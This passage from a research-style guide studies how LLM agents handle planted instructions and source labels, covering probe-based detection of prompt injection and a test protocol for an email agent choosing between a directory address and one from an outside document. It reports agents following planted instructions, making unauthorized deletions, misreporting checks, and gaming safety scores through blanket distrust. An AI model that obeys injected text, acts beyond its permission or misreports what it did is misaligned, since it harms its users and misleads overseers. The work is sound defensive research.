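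The same study gives a reason to be careful about asking a model to explain its choice. On 60 problems, Llama adopted the supplied answer 28 times. Replacing its hidden states with those from runs that rejected the answer reduced this to zero. Before answering, the model rated the supplied answer correct in 58 cases, with or without the replacement. When asked again after answering, it rated the supplied answer correct in 29 cases without the replacement and none with it. Since this later rating changed with the model's output, a model's account of which source it used could also be fitted to its answer.

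### Noticing a planted instruction and following it

Several developers have proposed using hidden states or attention to detect planted instructions. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (October 2026), Gupta and Tembey of the security company Operant AI reassessed five such signals. They adapted the methods to a common prompt format and tested them on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B.

For each model, they used 2,000 prompts with a planted instruction and 1,000 harmless ones. They split the prompts with planted instructions by whether the model had followed the instruction. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing each group from the harmless prompts.

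| Signal | Qwen, followed | Qwen, not followed | Gemma, followed | Gemma, not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention moving from the user's task to outside text | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Probe for exposure to a planted instruction | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe, measuring resemblance to system text | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Words associated with the hidden states | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
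| Probe trained on prompts with and without planted instructions | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

The last two signals were better at detecting instructions the models didn't follow. An obvious planted instruction may leave a strong internal trace because the model recognizes it as suspicious and rejects it. The other three signals were better at detecting instructions the models followed, so they may be closer to how outside text influences the response.

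Related work supports separating whether a model recognizes a planted instruction from whether the instruction influences it. Gupta and Tembey cite a study of Qwen3-8B in which Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns where their probe had correctly detected a planted instruction. In 47.0% of them, the model explicitly recognized the risk but did nothing to defend against it. Qin and colleagues built a detector that identified planted instructions in six models with an AUC of 1.000. The detector's score predicted which instructions would succeed with an AUC of 0.707, while a probe trained directly on success reached 0.953.

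The comparison in the table is not a causal test. The instructions that succeeded differed in wording from those that failed, and Gupta and Tembey had strengthened some of the attacks until they worked. These attacks made up 234 of Gemma's 569 successes. The signals might therefore respond to features of the successful wording. The study also used only one prompt format and two models of similar size.

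Their role measure was also an adaptation, since it used the system score of the outside text, whereas Ye and colleagues had linked obedience to the user score. The result is consistent with outside text having more influence when it resembles a more trusted role inside the model, but it doesn't replicate the original finding. None of the five signals identifies which outside source supplied a piece of information, which the email agent would need to know to choose between two addresses.

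### Controls for an internal result

A convincing search for a record of origin should start from the matched prompts of a channel-swap test. It should also vary style independently of role tags, so that tool results sometimes read like user messages and vice versa. The prompts need to match in length too, because when Syed and Yasaei first made harmless controls by deleting the planted instruction, their probes reached 100% accuracy from length alone.

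To test whether the probe detects more than a source's role, the tester should include sources that share a role, such as the company directory and a web page that both arrive as tool results. If only a file path or web address distinguishes them, the tester should evaluate the probe on paths and addresses that weren't used in training. Otherwise, the probe could memorize the names.

A probe's training and test data must not share instructions or phrasings. Leong showed why by splitting instructions into two arbitrary groups. A probe separated the groups with an AUC of 1.00 in Qwen and 0.93 in Llama when copies of an instruction could appear in both training and testing. The scores fell to 0.56 and 0.60 when none of the test instructions appeared in training. The probes had mostly memorized which instruction belonged to which group.

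A tester also needs to try the probe on datasets left out of its training. Gupta and Tembey describe work by Fomin in which probes learned to recognize the dataset a prompt came from, then did much worse on datasets left out of training. The tester should also report results for shuffled labels, for a classifier that sees only the text, and for a probe on the first layer. A probe should not easily separate synonyms for the same source, but it should still separate different sources when the wording changes.

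If the probe passes, the next step is to change the hidden states without changing the prompt. For the email agent, a tester could put the same address for Alice in a directory result in one run and in a web page in another, then copy the address's hidden states from the directory run into the web page run. If the agent uses a record of origin, it should become more likely to send the contract without asking. Copying in the other direction should make it less likely to do so. Copying states between two directory runs should have little effect, and so should a random change of the same size.

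The tester should also show that the method can change the agent's behavior in a case where the answer is known, so that a null result is informative. Testing fresh prompts and several models would help show whether the result generalizes. Finally, the tester should judge the outcome by the email the agent tries to send. Leong's original steering experiment counted a change only if the model stopped mentioning the delete tool, so it would have missed a model that named the tool while refusing to use it.

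## Building a test that could show provenance tracking, and reading the result

A tester who can't inspect an agent's hidden states can still control what the agent reads and record what it does. But an agent can pass a simple test without tracking provenance, for example by reacting to one familiar phrase or refusing everything from outside. A convincing test has to rule out these shortcuts together, because an agent that can't use one may still use another.

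### The protocol in order

Suppose the email agent can find an address for Alice in two ways. It can look her up in the company directory, which returns answers as tool results, or it can search a collection of outside documents, in which case the host pastes the retrieved passages into a user message.

1. State the claim and the authority rule. One suitable claim is that the agent uses an address when it comes from the directory and asks the user first when the same address comes from an outside document. Under the matching rule, a current directory record can settle the recipient and an outside document can't, whatever either text says about itself. The tester should run the test with and without the rule in the prompt, since a model can't be sure of guessing a company's policy.

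2. Run the directory, the search engine and the memory system during the test. The tester plants the same sentence about Alice in a directory record or in a document, and the software delivers it. The task should require both a lookup and a search in every run. The channel that doesn't carry the claim should return a similar entry about another employee, so that the tools and the structure of the conversation stay the same.

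3. Log the true origin outside the model. For each passage, the host software records which program returned it, in which call, and exactly what text reached the prompt. The model never sees this log. If the search engine cuts off the sentence about Alice, the log will show that the claim never arrived, and the tester can count that run separately instead of calling it a refusal.

4. Cross the channel with the source label. In half of the runs from each channel, the claim carries the label "trusted current record", and in the other half it carries "untrusted external note". The label therefore contradicts the channel in half of all runs.

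5. Vary the wording and style. Each channel should return ordinary sentences in some runs and structured fields in others, and firm claims in some runs and hedged ones in others. The tester should also rotate the addresses. Kawada and Kellis found that models more readily adopt a supplied answer that they already considered likely, so one plausible-looking address could distort the comparison.

6. Add delay and consolidation. The request to send the contract should come soon after the agent reads the address in some runs, after a long stretch of unrelated work in others, and in a new session in the rest. It shouldn't repeat the address. In some of the new sessions, the memory system should return the original text word for word instead of a rewritten note, so that the tester can separate the effect of delay from the effect of rewriting.

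7. Test unseen tools and labels. While developing the test, the tester sets aside some tool names, layouts and label wordings for the final runs. An agent might ignore the exact phrase "trusted current record" in a document but believe "verified by HR this morning". It might also recognize a familiar directory tool but not one with an unfamiliar name, even when the prompt explains what the tool does.

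8. Score actions and reports of origin separately. The action is the email that the agent tries to send, before any outside check can block it. The tester then asks, in a copy of the conversation, which source supplied the address, and compares the answer with the log. *TRACER* (2026), a system for tool-using agents, includes a strict rule for scoring such reports. The agent must name the right tool and the right call to it, and any text it quotes must appear in that call's output.

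An agent can act correctly and misreport the source, or the reverse, so the tester should publish separate scores for actions and source reports, along with how often the two agree. If the conversation contains two possible sources, guessing would get half of the reports right.

### Fixing the plan in advance

Every step of the protocol involves choices, such as how to word the prompt and what counts as a sent contract. A tester can easily try many versions and publish only the one that worked. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of a study of anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to pull a later estimate toward it. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

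Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. Some economists doubt that it helps when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easier to try many variations without reporting them all, so preregistration matters more. Vaccaro's template asks for exact model versions, full prompts, and the number of prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand. A researcher could still lie about those earlier trials, but the false statement would be on record.

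The plan can include rules for adjusting the test after a pilot. In one of Vaccaro's examples, researchers replace the questions with harder ones if pilot accuracy exceeds 90% and make the task easier if accuracy falls below 20%. A similar rule would help if the email agent adopted nearly every address in the pilot. The plan should also list the results that would make the experiment uninterpretable, as Leong's stopping rule did for the probes.

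A pilot also shows how much the model's behavior varies when the same request is repeated. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) had a hosted model rank ten candidate solutions and required an agreement of 0.99 when they repeated identical requests the next day. They got 0.78, although no recorded detail of the model or its server had changed. In a follow-up, agreement was 0.805 within a day and 0.800 across days, so most of the instability appeared within a day. They estimate that a pilot with about 2% of the study's calls would have shown that their thresholds were unattainable. A ranking of ten items can change in more ways than a choice of recipient, so the email test may be more stable, but the tester would need to measure that.

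Two further checks test the analysis. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes both, drawing on earlier work by Kaplan. A null test compares two sets of runs under identical conditions, and the analysis should find no effect. A positive control is a change that should have an effect, such as the user telling the agent to use the directory's address. If the test can't detect that effect, its failure to detect a channel effect is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

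To separate development from testing more strictly, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering the experiment for a model that hasn't been released yet, so the researcher can't have tuned the prompts on it. The plan has to define the eligible models precisely enough for an outsider to judge whether a new release qualifies. It also has to state what share of unusable outputs would make the researcher move on to the next eligible model.

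### Existing designs that cover part of the protocol

Zhan and colleagues' AuthMem-Bench comes closest to a test that could show provenance tracking. It follows a claim from a conversation through a stored note to a later action, and counts the action only if the agent calls the right tool with every argument correct. But the original conversations are prewritten, and the benchmark doesn't deliberately attach false labels to test whether they mislead the agent.

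Other studies have design features that AuthMem-Bench lacks. Bronder preregistered two experiments, including the statistical test and the treatment of unusable responses. Liao and colleagues separate the label from the claim and group their results by task when calculating uncertainty. Syed and Yasaei give the model the same tools in both channels. None of these designs makes a source label contradict a live channel, or compares the agent's own report of origin with a log. Wang and colleagues reviewed two existing memory benchmarks and found that neither tests whether a stored item can be traced to its source.

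### Reading the four combinations

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester runs 200 trials for each combination of channel and label and counts how often the agent sends the contract to the supplied address.

| Channel | Label | Adoption, model A | Adoption, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directory (trusted) | Trusted | 80% | 80% |
| Directory (trusted) | Untrusted | 30% | 74% |
| Outside document (untrusted) | Trusted | 78% | 14% |
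| Outside document (untrusted) | Untrusted | 28% | 10% |

If the tester had run only the combinations where the label matches the channel, both models would have looked sensitive to the source, with adoption falling from 80% to 28% in model A and from 80% to 10% in model B. The other two combinations show that the models are doing different things.

The channel effect is the average adoption rate for the directory minus the average for outside documents:

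$$\text{model A: } \frac{80+30}{2} - \frac{78+28}{2} = 2 \qquad \text{model B: } \frac{80+74}{2} - \frac{14+10}{2} = 65$$

The label effect is the average for trusted labels minus the average for untrusted ones:

$$\text{model A: } \frac{80+78}{2} - \frac{30+28}{2} = 50 \qquad \text{model B: } \frac{80+14}{2} - \frac{74+10}{2} = 5$$

Model A follows the label and almost ignores the channel, while model B does roughly the opposite. If the trials are independent, each effect has a standard error of

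$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{4}\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{200}}$$

where $p_k$ is the adoption rate in combination $k$. This gives 3.0 percentage points for model A and 2.7 for model B. The 95% intervals for model A are −4 to 8 points for the channel and 44 to 56 for the label. For model B, they are 60 to 70 for the channel and about 0 to 10 for the label.

Model A's small channel effect doesn't prove that it ignores the channel, because an effect of up to 8 points would fit the data. To claim that an effect is negligible, the tester should set a limit beforehand and show that the whole interval lies within it. With a limit of 5 points in either direction, model A's result would not qualify. Narrowing its interval to 2 points on either side would take about 1,800 independent trials per combination.

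Applying the authority rule to the same table gives each model a score. Suppose the agent asks the user whenever it doesn't adopt the address. Sending is then correct when the address comes from the directory, and asking is correct when it comes from an outside document. Model A is correct in 51% of trials, barely above the 50% that an agent would score by never using a supplied address. Model B is correct in 82.5%.

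### When trials share a task

The standard errors above are valid only if the trials are independent. A tester might instead write 20 tasks and run each one ten times per combination. An agent that misreads a task will probably misread it on most repeats, so these 200 trials provide less information than 200 different tasks would.

Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

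$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of trials per task, and $\rho$ measures how similar results from the same task are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different tasks, and 1 if they are identical. With ten trials per task and a $\rho$ of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, and standard errors grow by a factor of $\sqrt{5.5}$, or about 2.3. Model B's standard error rises from 2.7 to about 6 points. Its channel effect of 65 would still be clear, but its label effect of 5 could easily be zero or three times as large.

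Repeating the same tasks more times would barely help. The 200 trials are worth about 36 independent ones. Running each of the 20 tasks 100 times, for 2,000 trials per combination, would raise that number to only 40. Using 100 tasks with two runs each, still 200 trials, would raise it to 133.

Published evaluations show that the correction for clustering can be large. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) used 36 tasks with 13 runs each, and the design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4 across models and outcomes. Miller (2024) found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that grouping questions by passage made the standard error about three times as large on DROP, a reading test. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), clustering mattered little on average but a great deal in one comparison, with a median design effect of 1.88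 and a maximum of 31.5.

The tester should therefore use the same tasks in all four combinations, calculate each effect separately for every task, and treat those 20 numbers as the data. This also removes some noise, because subtracting one combination from another cancels out a task's tendency to make the agent send email regardless of the source. *evalci* (2026), a software library, can calculate clustered standard errors and correct for multiple comparisons. Without that correction, 20 comparisons with no real effects would produce one false positive on average at the usual 5% threshold.

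How trials should be grouped depends on the claim. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider range of questions that the set represents. A tester describing only the 20 tasks can ignore the uncertainty from choosing them, but a tester describing how the agent handles email has to include it. A claim about language models in general also has to allow for differences between models. When Leong did this for one deletion rate, the interval became 4.5 times as wide as when every trial was treated as independent.

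Lowering a model's temperature, which controls how freely it departs from its most probable next token, is a poor way to get steadier results. Miller advises against it because it changes the behavior under test. It can also make repeated runs nearly useless. In one of Leong's experiments, run at temperature 0 wherever the model allowed it, 25 notable cases contained only 12 distinct responses.

### What model B may be reading

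Model B's result is good evidence that the channel affects what it does, but the channel consists of several things. Suppose the directory always returned terse structured fields in a tool message, and the documents always supplied conversational prose in a user message. Model B could be reading the role markers, the formatting or the style typical of tools. The tester can separate these by changing one at a time:

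- To test the role markers, the host delivers the directory's text in a user message and the document's text in a tool message, with the wording and layout unchanged. If model B now prefers the document, it is following the markers.
- To test the formatting, the host restores the usual roles, and the tester swaps the layouts. The directory returns a sentence, and the document contains structured fields. The wording should stay as close as the layouts allow.
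- To test the style, the tester gives both texts the same layout, then makes the directory's answer conversational and the document's terse and impersonal. The probe results in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* are a reason to take this possibility seriously, since style often outweighed the role tags there.

The effect may also come from several cues at once. If the channel effect falls from 65 to 25 points when the tester swaps the layouts, then layout accounts for 20 points of the original effect, which is half of the drop. The other 45 points come from other differences between the channels. This calculation assumes that the influences add up, which the tester can check by running every combination of role, layout and style.

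Role markers can't separate two sources that both arrive as tool results, such as the company directory and a public contacts website. A further test should give both sources the same role, layout and style, so that only the tool call distinguishes them. If model B follows the directory, swapping the tools' names should reverse its preference.

### Errors and the direction they push

In this table, a plus sign marks an error that makes an agent look better at tracking provenance than it is (a false positive). A minus sign marks an error that hides real tracking (a false negative). Some errors can do either.

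| Error | Sign | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding blanket distrust | + | Include permitted claims that the agent has to use |
| Counting omission from memory as safety | + | Read the notes, and report errors as a share of stored claims |
| Using an inactive comparison message | + | Show that the message can change the answer |
| Crediting the model for an outside check | + | Log the actions the model proposes |
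| Treating repeats as independent | + | Calculate uncertainty by task |
| Testing at a ceiling or floor | − | Adjust the difficulty after a pilot |
| Offering unequal tools | + or − | Offer the same tools in every combination |
| Scoring by keyword | + or − | Score complete actions, and check a sample by hand |
| Missing a change in a hosted model | + or − | Mix all combinations in random order |
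| Discarding failed runs | + or − | Report them, and calculate the worst case |

An agent can get an excellent safety score by distrusting every claim, whatever its source. In one condition, Zhan and colleagues gave every stored claim the lowest authority of any source in its conversation. Agents then used only 5.1% of unapproved claims and 5.1% of approved ones, compared with about half of each when notes had no source information. This condition would have ranked among the best on a test that included only unapproved claims. A model can also score well by failing to store unapproved claims. In the one AuthMem-Bench result without upgrades, the model had stored none of them.

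The comparison condition can mislead a tester just as badly. Bronder's result changed when the comparison message was active, and some of Syed and Yasaei's scores changed sign when the tools were equal.

Keyword scoring can fail even when the keywords seem specific. Leong asked models to check a stored record for fabricated authority before acting, and a keyword search counted 148 of 150 GPT-4.1-mini responses as detecting the fabrication. When Leong repeated the experiment and kept the full responses, the search counted all 150, but there were none in which two AI judges agreed that the model had detected the fabrication. In 149, the model had repeated words from the instruction while saying it saw no sign of fabrication.

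The measured rate also depends on which actions the tester counts. Across 14,294 of Leong's trials, the average rate of unauthorized deletion was 1.21% under the rule fixed in advance, which counted only tool calls containing the protected folder's path. A later rule also counted calls to delete a parent folder, since these would delete the protected folder too, and the rate rose to 12.9%. Counting every deletion call raised it to 20.2%. For the email agent, the tester should count any action that sends the contract to the disputed address, including copying the address on an email or forwarding an earlier message to it.

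A hosted model can change while the test is running. If the tester runs all the directory trials on Monday and all the document trials on Friday, a change on Wednesday will look like a channel effect. Running the combinations in mixed order spreads the change across all of them. The result may still not hold if the model changes again, so the tester should repeat a fixed subset of the trials later.

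The tester can count every unusable response against the hypothesis. Bronder's first study had two unusable responses, both in the group with no recorded adoptions. Counting both as adoptions still left a gap of at least 50 percentage points, so the missing data couldn't have produced the gap.

### Graded conclusions

Each conclusion in the table needs its own evidence. If an agent ignores labels because the rule requires it to, its results can still support every conclusion after the first.

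| Conclusion | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Responds to labels | Changing only the label changes the agent's actions more than repeating identical prompts does, and the result holds for several wordings |
| Responds to the channel | Moving the same content between channels changes actions while the label varies independently, with equal tools, an active comparison and adoption rates away from 0% and 100% |
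| Distinguishes sources that share a role | The agent follows the authority rule when two sources have the same role, layout and style, including with unseen tools and labels |
| Keeps origin through storage | A live memory system rewrites the claim, the model's own note preserves its source, and a fresh copy of the model uses that source correctly |
| Keeps and uses origin across live channels | One agent meets the three preceding conditions with live retrieval, memory and tools, resists false labels, uses permitted claims, reports origins that match the log, and does so again in a preregistered repeat |

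Model A's results support only the first conclusion, and only provisionally until the tester tries other wordings. Model B's results support the second, if the tester also met the conditions on tools and comparisons. We can't conclude anything about storage from either model's results, because all the trials in the example took place within a single conversation.

The acceptable error rate depends on what the agent can do, so the table doesn't set one. Even zero errors in 200 independent trials would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 1.5%. If clustering made those trials equivalent to only 36 independent ones, the limit would be about 8%. Model B has a channel effect of 65 points, but it still sent 28 of 200 contracts to an address from an outside document whose text described it as a trusted record.
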